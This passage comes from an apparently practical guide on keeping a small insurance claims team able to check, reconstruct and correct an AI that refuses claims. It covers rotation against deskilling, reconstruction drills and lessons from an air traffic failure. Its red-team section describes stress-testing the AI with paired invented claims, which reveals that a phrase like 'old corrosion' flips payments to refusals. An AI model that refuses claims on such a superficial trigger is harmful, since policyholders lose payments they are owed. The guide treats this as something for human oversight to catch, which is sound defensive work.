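| More than 3 hours | The team asks a Level 3 engineer for help | Staff followed the rules for escalation, and the engineer didn't recognise the fault message |
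| More than 4 hours | The team asks the manufacturer, which finds the solution within about 30 minutes | Nobody had asked earlier |
| More than 6½ hours (15:24) | NERL begins to ease the restrictions, and lifts the last at 18:03 | Repair and testing |

A restart could not have solved the problem because the flight plan stayed at the front of a queue in a neighbouring system. Whenever the two systems reconnected, the neighbouring system sent the plan again and the flight planning system shut down again. Someone had to move the plan to a different queue. NERL's engineers knew each system well, but the manufacturer's engineers better understood how the two worked together. In a coverage table, the row for that connection would have listed no one at NERL.

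The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks down the estimate into 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It heard of no safety incidents caused by the failure.

A Level 2 engineer on site would have saved the 90-minute journey but still not known the answer. Asking people one after another took longer than the journey. If someone had called both the manufacturer and the Level 2 engineer after 34 minutes, the solution might have come about an hour after the failure. That is probably too optimistic, because the manufacturer said it worked faster thanks to the causes NERL's engineers had already ruled out. Repair and testing would also have taken time. Still, the call to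 the manufacturer came only after four hours, which was about as long as the stored flight data lasted.

The panel also criticised NERL for having no single person in charge of the incident and no clear documentation of how its systems connected. It considered the lack of an up-to-date map of those connections a major finding, whereas NERL had called it minor and said regular changes made such a map "effectively impossible" to maintain.

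### Setting the terms of the job

Expert A is the obvious candidate for the claims team's designated reconstructor, since she can already explain and redo most of a refusal. Before appointing her, the lead has to decide how close she should be to the daily decisions, where she should be when someone needs her, what else she may do, and whether she can stop the AI.

Someone who helps make the decisions knows what is going on and can notice trouble early, but she also shares the assumptions behind them and has her own work to defend. The same trade-off applied to the evaluators on the ships Hutchins studied, who watched the navigation without taking part. The advisors at Diablo Canyon and at Waterford in Louisiana were a sensible compromise, since they joined the shift handover but didn't operate the plants. Expert A should likewise attend the morning meeting, where she hears about new policy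 wordings and model updates, but she should not approve the AI's refusals. She will have to decide some large payments herself, and expert B should reconstruct those if anyone questions them.

Where she has to be depends mostly on the time budget. The team has 12 days to stop a repeated error among refusals, so she can be at home or away for a few days. An emergency repair leaves her only 45 minutes to read the file and send a plumber. A 90-minute journey would take twice that, so whoever is on call must be able to do everything from home. The team should test this by having her log in from home on a Sunday, because a login that works in the office may not work there.

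NERL also based its roster on planned maintenance rather than traffic. Specialist maintenance stopped on public holidays, so the specialists went home. Airlines and airports told the panel that this holiday was one of the busiest days of the year. An insurer could easily plan its roster the same way over Christmas, when half the team is on leave and a hard frost can burst hundreds of pipes.

Keeping specialists on site is expensive, and they may get too little practice to stay skilled. NERL calculated that having a Level 2 engineer at both of its centres at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. At the panel's estimate of the damage, this would pay for itself if it prevented one such failure every four to nine years. That is a generous assumption, because an engineer on site would not have prevented this one. NERL also doubted that it could keep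 the extra engineers skilled, since its Level 2 engineers learn by working on projects and the extra ones would mostly be waiting for faults. The panel recommended matching on-site cover to demand, with more of it in the busy summer months.

In a team of eight, the reconstructor will probably need a second job. The lead should choose a job that can be put on hold when something goes wrong. NERL's Level 2 engineers could set their projects aside in an emergency, but a fire brigade leader would get busy during one. Expert A can go on disputing builders' invoices, since a builder can wait a week. She shouldn't phone the regulator during an incident, because the compliance officer can do that.

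If the AI stopped, somebody would have to find out why, but everyone would want her to decide claims by hand. Without her, the other seven could decide at most 112 claims a day, compared with 128 for all eight. The real loss would be greater, because she is one of only two people who can judge a leak. The lead could reasonably let her work on claims while the engineer looks for the cause, as long as she stops when he needs her.

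Deciding how much authority to give this person is harder. Advice is easy to ignore, and according to the NRC study, many plants had their advisors licensed as operators partly so that crews would listen to them. But Knight Capital's technology team had the power to change its system and made the failure worse. At NERL, the Level 3 engineers knew the systems best but could change a live one only through a Level 1 or Level 2 engineer.

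Expert A should be able to pause part of the AI's work but not change the AI. If she finds the same mistake in two refusals under the gradual-leak exclusion within a week, she may send all such claims to a person until the team understands the cause. Deciding them would take one expert's full time, so a mistaken pause would waste a few days' work, whereas a mistaken change to the AI could affect thousands of claims before anyone noticed.

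### A role description

Expert A's role description could fit on one page.

| Item | What the lead writes down |
|---|---|
| Task | Find wrong refusals, establish why the AI made them and report each finding under her own name |
| Hours | Full time, with about 30 hours a week that nobody else may use |
| Access | Original claim files, logs, earlier policy wordings, re-runs on the model version that made the decision, and a login that works from home |
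| Training | Two hours a week with the engineer, working through real refusals, starting with missing files |
| Deputy | Expert B, with the same access, who reports his own findings every week |
| Authority | May pause refusals under one exclusion. May not change the AI. Only the lead may end a pause, after reading a written explanation |
| Asking for help | If an error is spreading and she has no cause after 30 minutes, she calls the engineer. After 60 minutes, she calls the AI vendor, even if the engineer is still looking |
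| Excluded work | Approving refusals, and phone duty during an incident |

The rule about asking for help comes from the air traffic failure. Engineers who are making some progress will usually want another half-hour, so the decision to call the vendor should depend on how much time has passed. The lead should also check that the insurer's contract entitles the team to an answer on a public holiday.

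The number of protected hours is based on the work the team has already agreed to do. Expert A spends 20 hours a week redoing eight sampled refusals a day, and another 2.5 hours redoing one old claim a day with a known answer. She also finds about two wrong refusals a week, and explaining them takes an afternoon each, or eight hours in all. This work totals 30.5 hours. After two hours of training, she has seven hours left for complaints, which is enough to redo 14 claims, or fewer than two if each also needs a full explanation.

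This is a lot of time for 200 refusals a day, and expert B's share is nearly as large, but deciding all 200 by hand would take 12 or 13 people. If complaints need more than seven hours a week, the lead should take the extra time from work other than the sample, because the sample is the easiest thing to cut and nobody outside the team would notice.

The deputy needs to do the job regularly, not just be named on the form. The CAA panel learned that the expertise to maintain NERL's existing flight data systems would in effect be gone by 2030, as the staff who knew them retired. NERL planned to deploy the replacement that year, after earlier plans had aimed for the 2000s. Expert A could leave with far less notice than NERL had of those retirements.

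When expert B goes on holiday, expert A can redo all 16 sampled refusals each day for a few days, but over two weeks her other work would pile up. Redoing eight a day would be better. If one refusal in 20 is wrong and she misses a fifth of the wrong ones, she still has an 80 percent chance of catching at least one in a working week.

### When the role exists only on paper

A designated role can fade while the name stays on the organisation chart. At Dresden, the advisor was in the building and officially in post, but he was on the phone. The lead can look for several signs that the same is happening to her reconstructor:

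- **A month passes without a wrong refusal.** If one in 20 is wrong and expert A catches four-fifths of those she sees, the chance of finding none in 160 checks is about one in 700. The AI may have improved, but she may also have stopped looking. The old claims with known answers will help the lead tell which.
- **Her findings repeat the AI's own account.** The system should show re-runs and opened photographs for every explanation she signs. These don't prove that she paid attention, but if they are missing, she can't have done the work.
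- **Other work has filled her protected hours.** The lead should look at what expert A did during the last outage or rush of complaints, because an ordinary week won't show whether the arrangement holds.
- **The deputy has reported nothing for a month, or his login has expired.** The team then has one reconstructor, whatever the role description says.
- **Nobody acts on what she finds.** If she has reported the same mistake three times and the AI is still making it, the problem lies with the lead. She should answer every finding in writing within a few days, even if the answer is that the insurer will live with the error.

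The lead would have trouble noticing the last sign because it would reflect her own neglect. The compliance officer could count unanswered findings each month and send the number to the lead's manager.

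## Rotating people through manual work

Expert B can stand in for expert A only if B keeps deciding claims himself, and the three reviewers have never decided any. *Rotation* means moving people through manual work or oversight posts on a schedule, so that several of them stay practised. To set the schedule, the lead needs to know how quickly people lose a skill they stop using.

### How fast skills fade

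*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost no skill immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they scored over one standard deviation lower. A drop that large puts the average trainee below the level that five out of six trainees had reached at the end of training. Skill at tasks that required problem solving and decisions declined more than skill at physical tasks, by 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75, averaged across all intervals. Most of the data came from laboratories, where people often learned artificial tasks such as mazes.

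A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore still work fairly quickly while making more mistakes, and a lead who counts finished claims would be slow to notice the decline.

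These rates are only a starting guess for insurance claims. The 2025 review covers skills with a physical component, such as resuscitating a patient. Deciding a claim is nearly all judgement, which the 1998 results suggest fades faster. The insurer's two experts may forget more slowly, though, because they decided claims for years, while most people in such studies had recently finished a course. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews that considered practice beyond first mastery the best protection against forgetting.

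The nearest thing to evidence for rotation is Tatel's (2023) dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, on which the 2025 review is based. It compared studies in which people had occasional chances to perform the skill with studies in which they had none. Occasional practice reduced the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is most of the average monthly loss, but made no clear difference to speed. The size of the effect is uncertain because only a tenth of the accuracy results involved such chances and the studies differed in other ways.

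Tatel also suspects that many studies understate how much people forget, because people relearn during the test itself. If a golfer misses the first putt by more than two feet and then lands the other nine within six inches of the hole, the average looks respectable despite the bad first attempt. That first attempt matters in emergency repairs, where the person on call has 45 minutes to decide a single claim and, unlike somebody working through a backlog of complaints, has no time to warm up.

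### What pilots lose first

NASA researcher Casner studied which parts of a pilot's job suffer most when automation does the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers removed the automation in stages. According to Inside Science, the pilots first steered by hand using directions from a computer, then worked out the directions from their instruments. With all the automation off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be.

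*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as following the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". The general lesson, according to NASA slides, is that well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not. Testing 16 pilots once can show which skills are weak, but not how far each pilot has declined.

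For the claims team, opening the file, filling in the form and writing the letter are the equivalent of steering, while judging whether a policyholder could have noticed a leak is closer to keeping track of position. An expert who reads the AI's summary of the photographs before deciding a claim "by hand" is like a pilot flying manually with the map on, because she practises the steps she would have remembered anyway instead of the judgement.

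### Losing a skill and never forming it

The insurer's experts and reviewers have different problems. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish three ways in which medical trainees can end up without a skill. *Deskilling* is losing it through disuse, as expert B lost his sense of what repairs cost. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire it, as happened to the reviewers with leaks. *Mis-skilling* is learning it wrongly. A reviewer who has read hundreds of letters that treat "old corrosion" as proof of a gradual leak may come to believe that it is, and would then refuse the same claims even when working without the AI.

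Refresher practice suits only the first problem. Someone who never had the skill needs teaching, and someone who learned it wrongly needs another person to notice and correct the mistake. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched how often they were right. Practice without correction would probably make such a student more confident in the wrong rule.

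The best-known evidence of deskilling through AI comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648.

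The researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so something else may have changed. For example, the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Still, the result casts doubt on whether rotation is enough, because these experienced doctors kept working without the AI on many of their patients and still seem to have got worse. Three months is also very fast for ordinary forgetting. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, in which case the remedy would depend more on attention than on hours of practice.

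### Learning with an AI at hand

Researchers have studied never-skilling in randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

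The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to reconstruction. The developers with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

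How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal.

| What developers did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
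| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny. The developers chose how to use the AI, so some may have learned more because they were more curious rather than because of how they used it. Anthropic also notes that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict what people know months later.

Results differ across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work.

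*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether software can push people towards the better habit. The study divided 78 novice programmers into three equal groups and gave them up to 90 minutes to build a course timetable application. One group worked by hand and another used AI freely. The third also used AI, but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before adding it. A second AI marked the explanations and sent back those that only restated the code. People needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

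Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, planted a fault in each person's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group | Average building time | Failed to repair the fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes, with 42% of the requirements met | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| AI, no conditions | 48 minutes | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| AI, with explanations | 65 minutes | 10 of 26 (39%) |

Having to explain the code took 16 extra minutes and roughly halved the failures. The fault was in code people had added about an hour earlier, so we can learn little from the experiment about memory over months. Sankaranarayanan concedes that slowing people down may have helped regardless of what they had to write. The group that worked by hand had finished much less of the application, so its result is harder to compare.

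The three reviewers currently resemble the developers who had the AI write everything. The lead can change that a little without taking them off their job. For five refusals a day, each reviewer opens the photographs before reading the AI's letter and writes two sentences on whether the exclusion applies. At ten minutes per refusal, this takes each reviewer 50 minutes a day, which they would otherwise spend on about seven letters. An expert reads a few of the reviewers' answers each week and corrects them.

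### What rotation adds and what it costs

If only a designated reconstructor and a deputy can reconstruct the AI's decisions, the team could lose that ability if both resign in the same year. If the lead rotates everyone through manual work, more people keep some of that ability, and each learns what the others look for in a file.

Aviation has the longest experience with scheduled manual practice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* connects accidents such as the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447 with the industry's advice that pilots regularly fly by hand. The aircraft stalled over the Atlantic after its automatic system handed control to the crew. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons similarly keep up their ability to work without AI and take periodic tests of it. Casner's results suggest that what people practice matters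 as much as how often they do it.

People can also rotate through each other's jobs, which researchers call *cross-training*. In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1996), two-person student teams flew a simulated aircraft. Teams whose members had learned about each other's jobs worked together and performed better. *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) found in two experiments that cross-training gave team members a more similar picture of how they should work together, and that they then coordinated better and helped each other more. Both studies used newly formed teams on short simulated missions, so the benefit may be smaller in an office where people have worked side by side for years.

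Moving people around can also leave a team's transactive memory out of date. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance*, studied groups that combined old and new members. The groups tended to keep the old members' division of knowledge even though it no longer fitted the current membership, and this hurt their performance. In a follow-up experiment, the problem shrank when the old members first thought about what the group collectively knew.

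On the claims team, a reviewer could take a question about a missing photograph to the engineer's desk and find someone there who has never opened a log. The lead can limit the confusion by moving one person at a time and spending ten minutes at the start of each turn going over who now answers which questions. Complaints should go to expert A no matter who is on manual work that day.

None of these studies measured whether rotation helps a team recover when its AI fails. *Deskilling and Up-Skilling in an Information Systems Context* (Hoffrén, 2018), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, recommends job rotation to counter the loss of expertise but doesn't test it. The case for rotation therefore rests on fairly good evidence that unused skills fade, weaker evidence that occasional practice slows the loss, and an assumption that the same holds for deciding claims. That is enough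 to justify an inexpensive rotation schedule and continued checks on whether it works.

### A schedule for the team of eight

The simplest schedule gives everyone one manual day a month, which comes to 16 claims each and 128 in all. With 21 working days in a month, this takes eight of the team's 168 person-days, or about 5 percent.

The lead can check whether a month is the right interval by dividing the loss she will accept by the loss per month. If she accepts a quarter of a standard deviation, the 2025 rate for accuracy allows about three months between turns. If judgement fades one and a half times as fast as physical skill, which is roughly the ratio in Arthur and colleagues' figures, she has about two months. With monthly turns, somebody can then miss one through illness and still be within the limit. The calculation is crude, and the lead should replace it with the team's own results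 as soon as she has some.

She can get those results by starting and ending each manual day with four old claims whose correct answers the team already knows, given in random order and without the AI's decision. If people do clearly worse on the first four than on the last four, they are relearning the work every time, and the interval between manual days is too long. Four claims from one person are too few to judge by, so she has to pool the results across reviewers and days. If the reviewers do six manual days a month between them, she will have 72 first claims and 72 last claims after three months. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as 35 percent wrong against 20 percent, but not a small one.

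The eight claims in the middle of the day can be live. If the person and the AI agree, the decision goes out; otherwise an expert decides, so that no policyholder is harmed by someone else's practice. If they disagree on a fifth of the 64 live claims a month, an expert will spend six to seven hours a month deciding them, and some of the disagreements will expose mistakes by the AI.

Choosing claims at random would waste most of the day. Of 16 random claims, nine or ten would be payments of up to €200, which the lead has already decided the team needn't practise. One or two would be refusals, and only about one refusal in 12 depends on the gradual-leak exclusion. The lead should therefore pick the classes the team has to cover and include plenty of leaks. About half the claims should be ones the AI paid, since people who see only refused claims will learn to refuse. She can also schedule the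 sessions to match the work. The team should practise on burst pipes in November, before the frost, and on a new exclusion in the week the insurer introduces it.

Giving everyone equal turns is fair but not very useful. The experts already redo eight refusals a day each, so another day of refusals would add little. The reviewers need far more than one day. At 16 claims a month, a reviewer decides 192 in a year, as many as a trainee in the old claims department would have decided in 12 working days. Practice meant to maintain a skill takes too long to teach one, so each reviewer should begin with a block of training.

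Reviewer 3 goes first because she can already assess damage from photographs. For ten weeks, she spends two days a week deciding claims by hand. With feedback, each claim takes her an hour at first, so she decides about 160. An expert spends ten minutes on each one, or less than three hours a week, and asks for her reasons even when the answer is right, so that the expert would notice if she had picked up the AI's rule about corrosion. No study shows how many claims are enough, so the training should continue until she passes the test the experts took, with new claims, and then the next reviewer starts.

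Once all three have finished, the lead can divide the same eight days differently.

| Member | Manual time a month | Claims | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | Two days | 32 | Refusals and payments, with many leaks |
| Expert A | Half a day | 8 | Emergency repairs, against the clock |
| Expert B | Half a day | 8 | Claims with repairs to price at current rates |
| Engineer | Half a day, beside an expert | 8 | Files with missing or contradictory documents |
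| Lead | Half a day, beside an expert | 8 | Claims on which the experts disagreed |
| Compliance officer | None | 0 | – |

The total is still 128 claims. In half a day a month, the engineer will learn what an expert looks for in a photograph, though he won't become a claims handler. The lead has to settle disagreements between experts, so she should know what they are disagreeing about. The compliance officer counts the unanswered findings and can do that better without taking part in the decisions.

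The main drawback is easy to miss in the reviewers' row. When one reviewer is deciding claims by hand, the other two each have about 100 refusal letters to approve, with less than five minutes per letter instead of seven. This would happen on six days a month under the final schedule, and on two days a week during the training. Unless the lead pays for cover or lets some letters wait until the next day, giving reviewers this practice will make the checking worse.

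A monthly turn is also too infrequent for whoever is on call for emergency repairs, because even their first decision has real consequences. That person should decide one old emergency claim at the start of each on-call week, from home, with a 45-minute limit.

### When the manual day becomes a formality

People often use an AI when one is available, even if they have agreed not to. Before their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin ran two trials on a platform where they couldn't record screens. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did in the second, after more explicit instructions. The researchers then moved to another platform and checked the screen recordings. The insurer's staff have more reason to cooperate than anonymous online workers, but they also have letters piling up. On a manual day, the system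 should hide the AI's decisions and summaries and switch off the assistant, so that nobody has to rely on willpower.

Unusual speed is a good warning sign. A reviewer who finishes 16 claims before lunch has spent about 15 minutes on each, half the usual time, and has probably chosen easy files or found a shortcut. The system should assign the claims so that reviewers can't choose easy ones. If a person's decisions match the AI's on every live claim for months, even when the AI was wrong, the lead should find out how that person is making them.

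Swapped turns do more damage than the monthly count of claims shows. Reviewer 3 likes the work and is good at it, so her colleagues will gladly let her take their days, and the total will still be 128. The lead should therefore track how many days have passed since each person last decided a refusal without help. This also guards against the unnoticed skill loss that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described.

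Most schedules probably fail because turns get cancelled. The lead will cancel the manual day when complaints surge, which is when the team is most likely to need the skill, and nothing bad will happen that month. She can postpone a turn by up to four weeks, but if someone goes two months without a turn, she should delete their *redo* entries from the coverage table until they pass the test again. If that leaves only one name for a step, she has to explain the gap to her own manager, which gives her a better incentive to keep the schedule than a calendar reminder does.

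## Testing the team with red teams and drills

The rotation schedule shows the lead how often people decide claims by hand. To learn whether they could work out why the AI refused a claim, she has to give them a refusal to explain. A *red team* is a group assigned to challenge a system or a team and expose its weaknesses. Red teams run several kinds of exercise, and most don't test this ability, though many organisations would leave the testing to them.

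A red team can attack the AI. At the insurer, it might submit pairs of invented claims that differ in one detail and find that the words "old corrosion" change the decision from payment to refusal. The insurer needs to know that, but the test would give the same result even if nobody on the team could judge a leak.

A red team can also challenge the team's judgement, for example by arguing against the lead's plan to raise the limit for unchecked payments. Or it can run a *reconstruction drill*, in which someone gets an old decision and must work out how the AI reached it and whether it was right. Only the drill measures the ability to reconstruct decisions. An insurer could attack its AI every year and fix every fault it found, and still end up with only one person who can explain a refusal.

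### Arguing against the team

Research on challenging a team's judgement mostly concerns the *devil's advocate*, a person assigned to argue against what the group is inclined to do. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk also report, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, that earlier studies favoured the technique over relying on experts without any conflict.

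Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Some groups knew the advocate's own opinion, which either matched or contradicted the assigned argument, and others didn't. According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the sincere and the assigned dissenters made identical arguments. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate, as measured by the number and quality of the groups' solutions. An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

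These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned dissent with no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with genuine dissent. An assigned devil's advocate is probably better than no dissenter but worse than a colleague who actually disagrees. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that a lone challenger frees other people from the majority's influence even when the challenger is wrong.

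The claims team can get sincere dissent with little effort by having both experts decide the same claim without seeing each other's answer. They will sometimes disagree, and each will believe what they say, so the lead has little need to appoint a devil's advocate. She also shouldn't count a lively argument as evidence that the team can reconstruct a decision, since someone can argue well against a refusal without ever opening its logs.

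### Planting errors

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for years. *Threat image projection* is software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether the item was planted. In the EU, screeners who miss too many planted items need extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

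But screeners did worse in covert tests than their scores on planted images suggested, finding 79 percent of the items. This may be partly because some planted images look odd. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such flaws seem to have a small effect. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that without badly aligned items, screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent. Buser and colleagues also suspect that screeners learned to recognise images they had seen before.

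Planted errors can improve performance as well as measure it, because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search screens full of letters for a rare target. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of the other targets that students found from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. In another, students looked for two kinds of target but the researchers planted only one, and students got no better at finding the other kind. Searching for a letter T is much simpler than judging a claim, but the finding is a reason not to plant the same mistake every month. Experts who keep seeing wrongly refused leak claims may get better at catching those and no better at noticing a missing photograph.

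The lead already plants errors of this kind by adding old claims to the experts' piles. Like the screeners' test, these claims check whether an expert notices a wrong refusal, but not whether the expert can explain why the AI made it.

### Rehearsing outages

Some software companies rehearse failures through *chaos engineering*, which began at Netflix. Engineers deliberately break part of a system and watch what happens to the rest. Other companies act out an incident around a table.

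On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost the network that connects its data centres, and its services went down worldwide. Facebook (2021) credited its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, with preparing its engineers to restore services without overloading its systems. It also admitted that it had never rehearsed losing that network. The drills apparently helped with the part of the recovery that engineers had practised.

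*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later near miss at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which a faulty update shut down the software needed to undo it. The update affected one data centre, and engineers restarted the software with a special recovery tool. Engineers hardly ever use the tool because such outages are very rare, so Meta makes its teams practise with it regularly.

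Neither account shows how long recovery would have taken without the drills, and broader evidence is weak. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of people who build and run software, found that only 40 percent tested disaster recovery on live systems at least once a year. Organisations that did were more likely to report high availability, meaning that their services stayed up as promised. This is a correlation, and well-run organisations may be better at both. The survey did not measure how much drills sped up recovery.

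Shorter recovery times were one of the two benefits that respondents named most often in Gremlin's *State of Chaos Engineering*, but Gremlin sells chaos engineering tools. Vendors also produced 32 of the 50 practitioner sources that Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a wider literature review, recommends tracking recovery time but illustrates the point with a hypothetical online shop.

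A shorter recovery time doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more skilled. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes an AI tool that ranks the likely causes of a failure in a mobile app. Its top suggestion was right half the time, and the cause was among its first five suggestions 88 percent of the time. The paper estimates that developers would need about ten minutes to find a cause with the tool, instead of the roughly three hours engineers had been spending. That is useful, but a team whose times improved this way might be slower than before if the tool failed. The lead should note which tools people use in a drill and run some drills without the AI assistant.

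### Running a reconstruction drill

*Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, Google's chapter on training the engineers who keep its services running, describes a class that comes close to a reconstruction drill. In the scenario, the whole Google News team has disappeared, and the students have to work out how the service operates without help from its owners. They trace a query through Google's systems, draw a diagram, and learn to look for a second route when they think they have found the only one. Each student then does the same for a service at work and shows the result to a senior engineer.

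The claims team can use real decisions in its drills instead of an invented scenario. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, a guide by Google staff, suggests re-creating past incidents. The compliance officer runs the drill because they take no part in deciding claims.

1. The officer rolls a die to choose the kind of claim. A one or two means a random refusal from the daily sample, a three or four means a refusal known to be wrong, and a five or six means a claim the AI paid. Nobody gets a claim they have already examined.
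2. The officer prepares the decision record without the AI's decision or its explanation. This means removing the refusal letter and everything that happened afterwards, such as a complaint or a late payment.
3. The clock starts. The person decides the claim from the original evidence and writes down an answer and an amount.
4. The officer reveals what the AI decided, but not the reasons it gave. The person uses the logs and re-runs to look for the cause.
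5. The person proposes a correction, both for this policyholder and for any other claims with the same error. If the AI was right, the correct proposal is to change nothing.
6. The clock stops when the person hands in the findings, or after four hours.

The die matters because a purely random draw would seldom test anyone on a mistake. If one refusal in 20 is wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that ten random refusals are all correct. The mix also has to include sound decisions, as in the lead's two-hour test.

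Removing later events matters just as much. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) tested software that diagnoses faults in large computer systems. The software solved all five cases in one set, but the evidence included the planted fault, labelled as such. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't show the software could find a hidden cause from symptoms alone. A late payment of €4,200 in the kitchen file would also give away the answer.

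The officer records three results for each drill.

| Result | What counts as success | For the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | The AI's answer changes in most re-runs when the engineer removes the suspected cause, and the person judges correctly whether the policy supports the decision | The words "old corrosion"; the exclusion doesn't cover a leak behind a fixed panel |
| Time taken | Within four hours for a refusal, or 45 minutes for an emergency repair | 2 hours 50 minutes |
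| Correction proposed | It puts this claim right without spoiling correct decisions on other claims | Pay €4,200 and have a person check refusals that rest on the same words |

The correction needs its own score because someone can find the cause of an error and still propose a fix that makes things worse. Telling the AI to ignore corrosion would fix the kitchen claim, but the insurer might then pay for leaks that had been dripping for years. The engineer can test a proposed change to the AI on 20 old leak claims with known answers before anyone accepts it.

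The lead should keep the three results separate when she chooses a remedy. Someone who is still testing the right cause when the four hours run out may need faster tools or more practice with the logs, while someone who reports the wrong cause after one hour needs to learn more about leaks.

In some drills, the officer should announce that expert A or the engineer is unavailable. The drill then checks the coverage table's prediction of which steps the others will be unable to do. About once a quarter, the officer can also send an old complaint under an invented name through the normal customer channel. Like the covert tests at the airport, this covers parts of the job that an announced drill leaves out, such as noticing the complaint and getting it to someone who can answer. The team should know that these tests happen, but not when.

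A drill covers one decision at a time, so the team needs a separate exercise to find out whether it could get through a full day of claims without the AI.

### How much a score can prove

Suppose expert B succeeds in nine out of ten drills, meaning that he finds the cause and proposes a sound correction within the time limit. The lead can't conclude from this that he can reconstruct 90 percent of refusals, because someone who succeeds only 70 percent of the time still has a 15 percent chance of scoring nine or ten.

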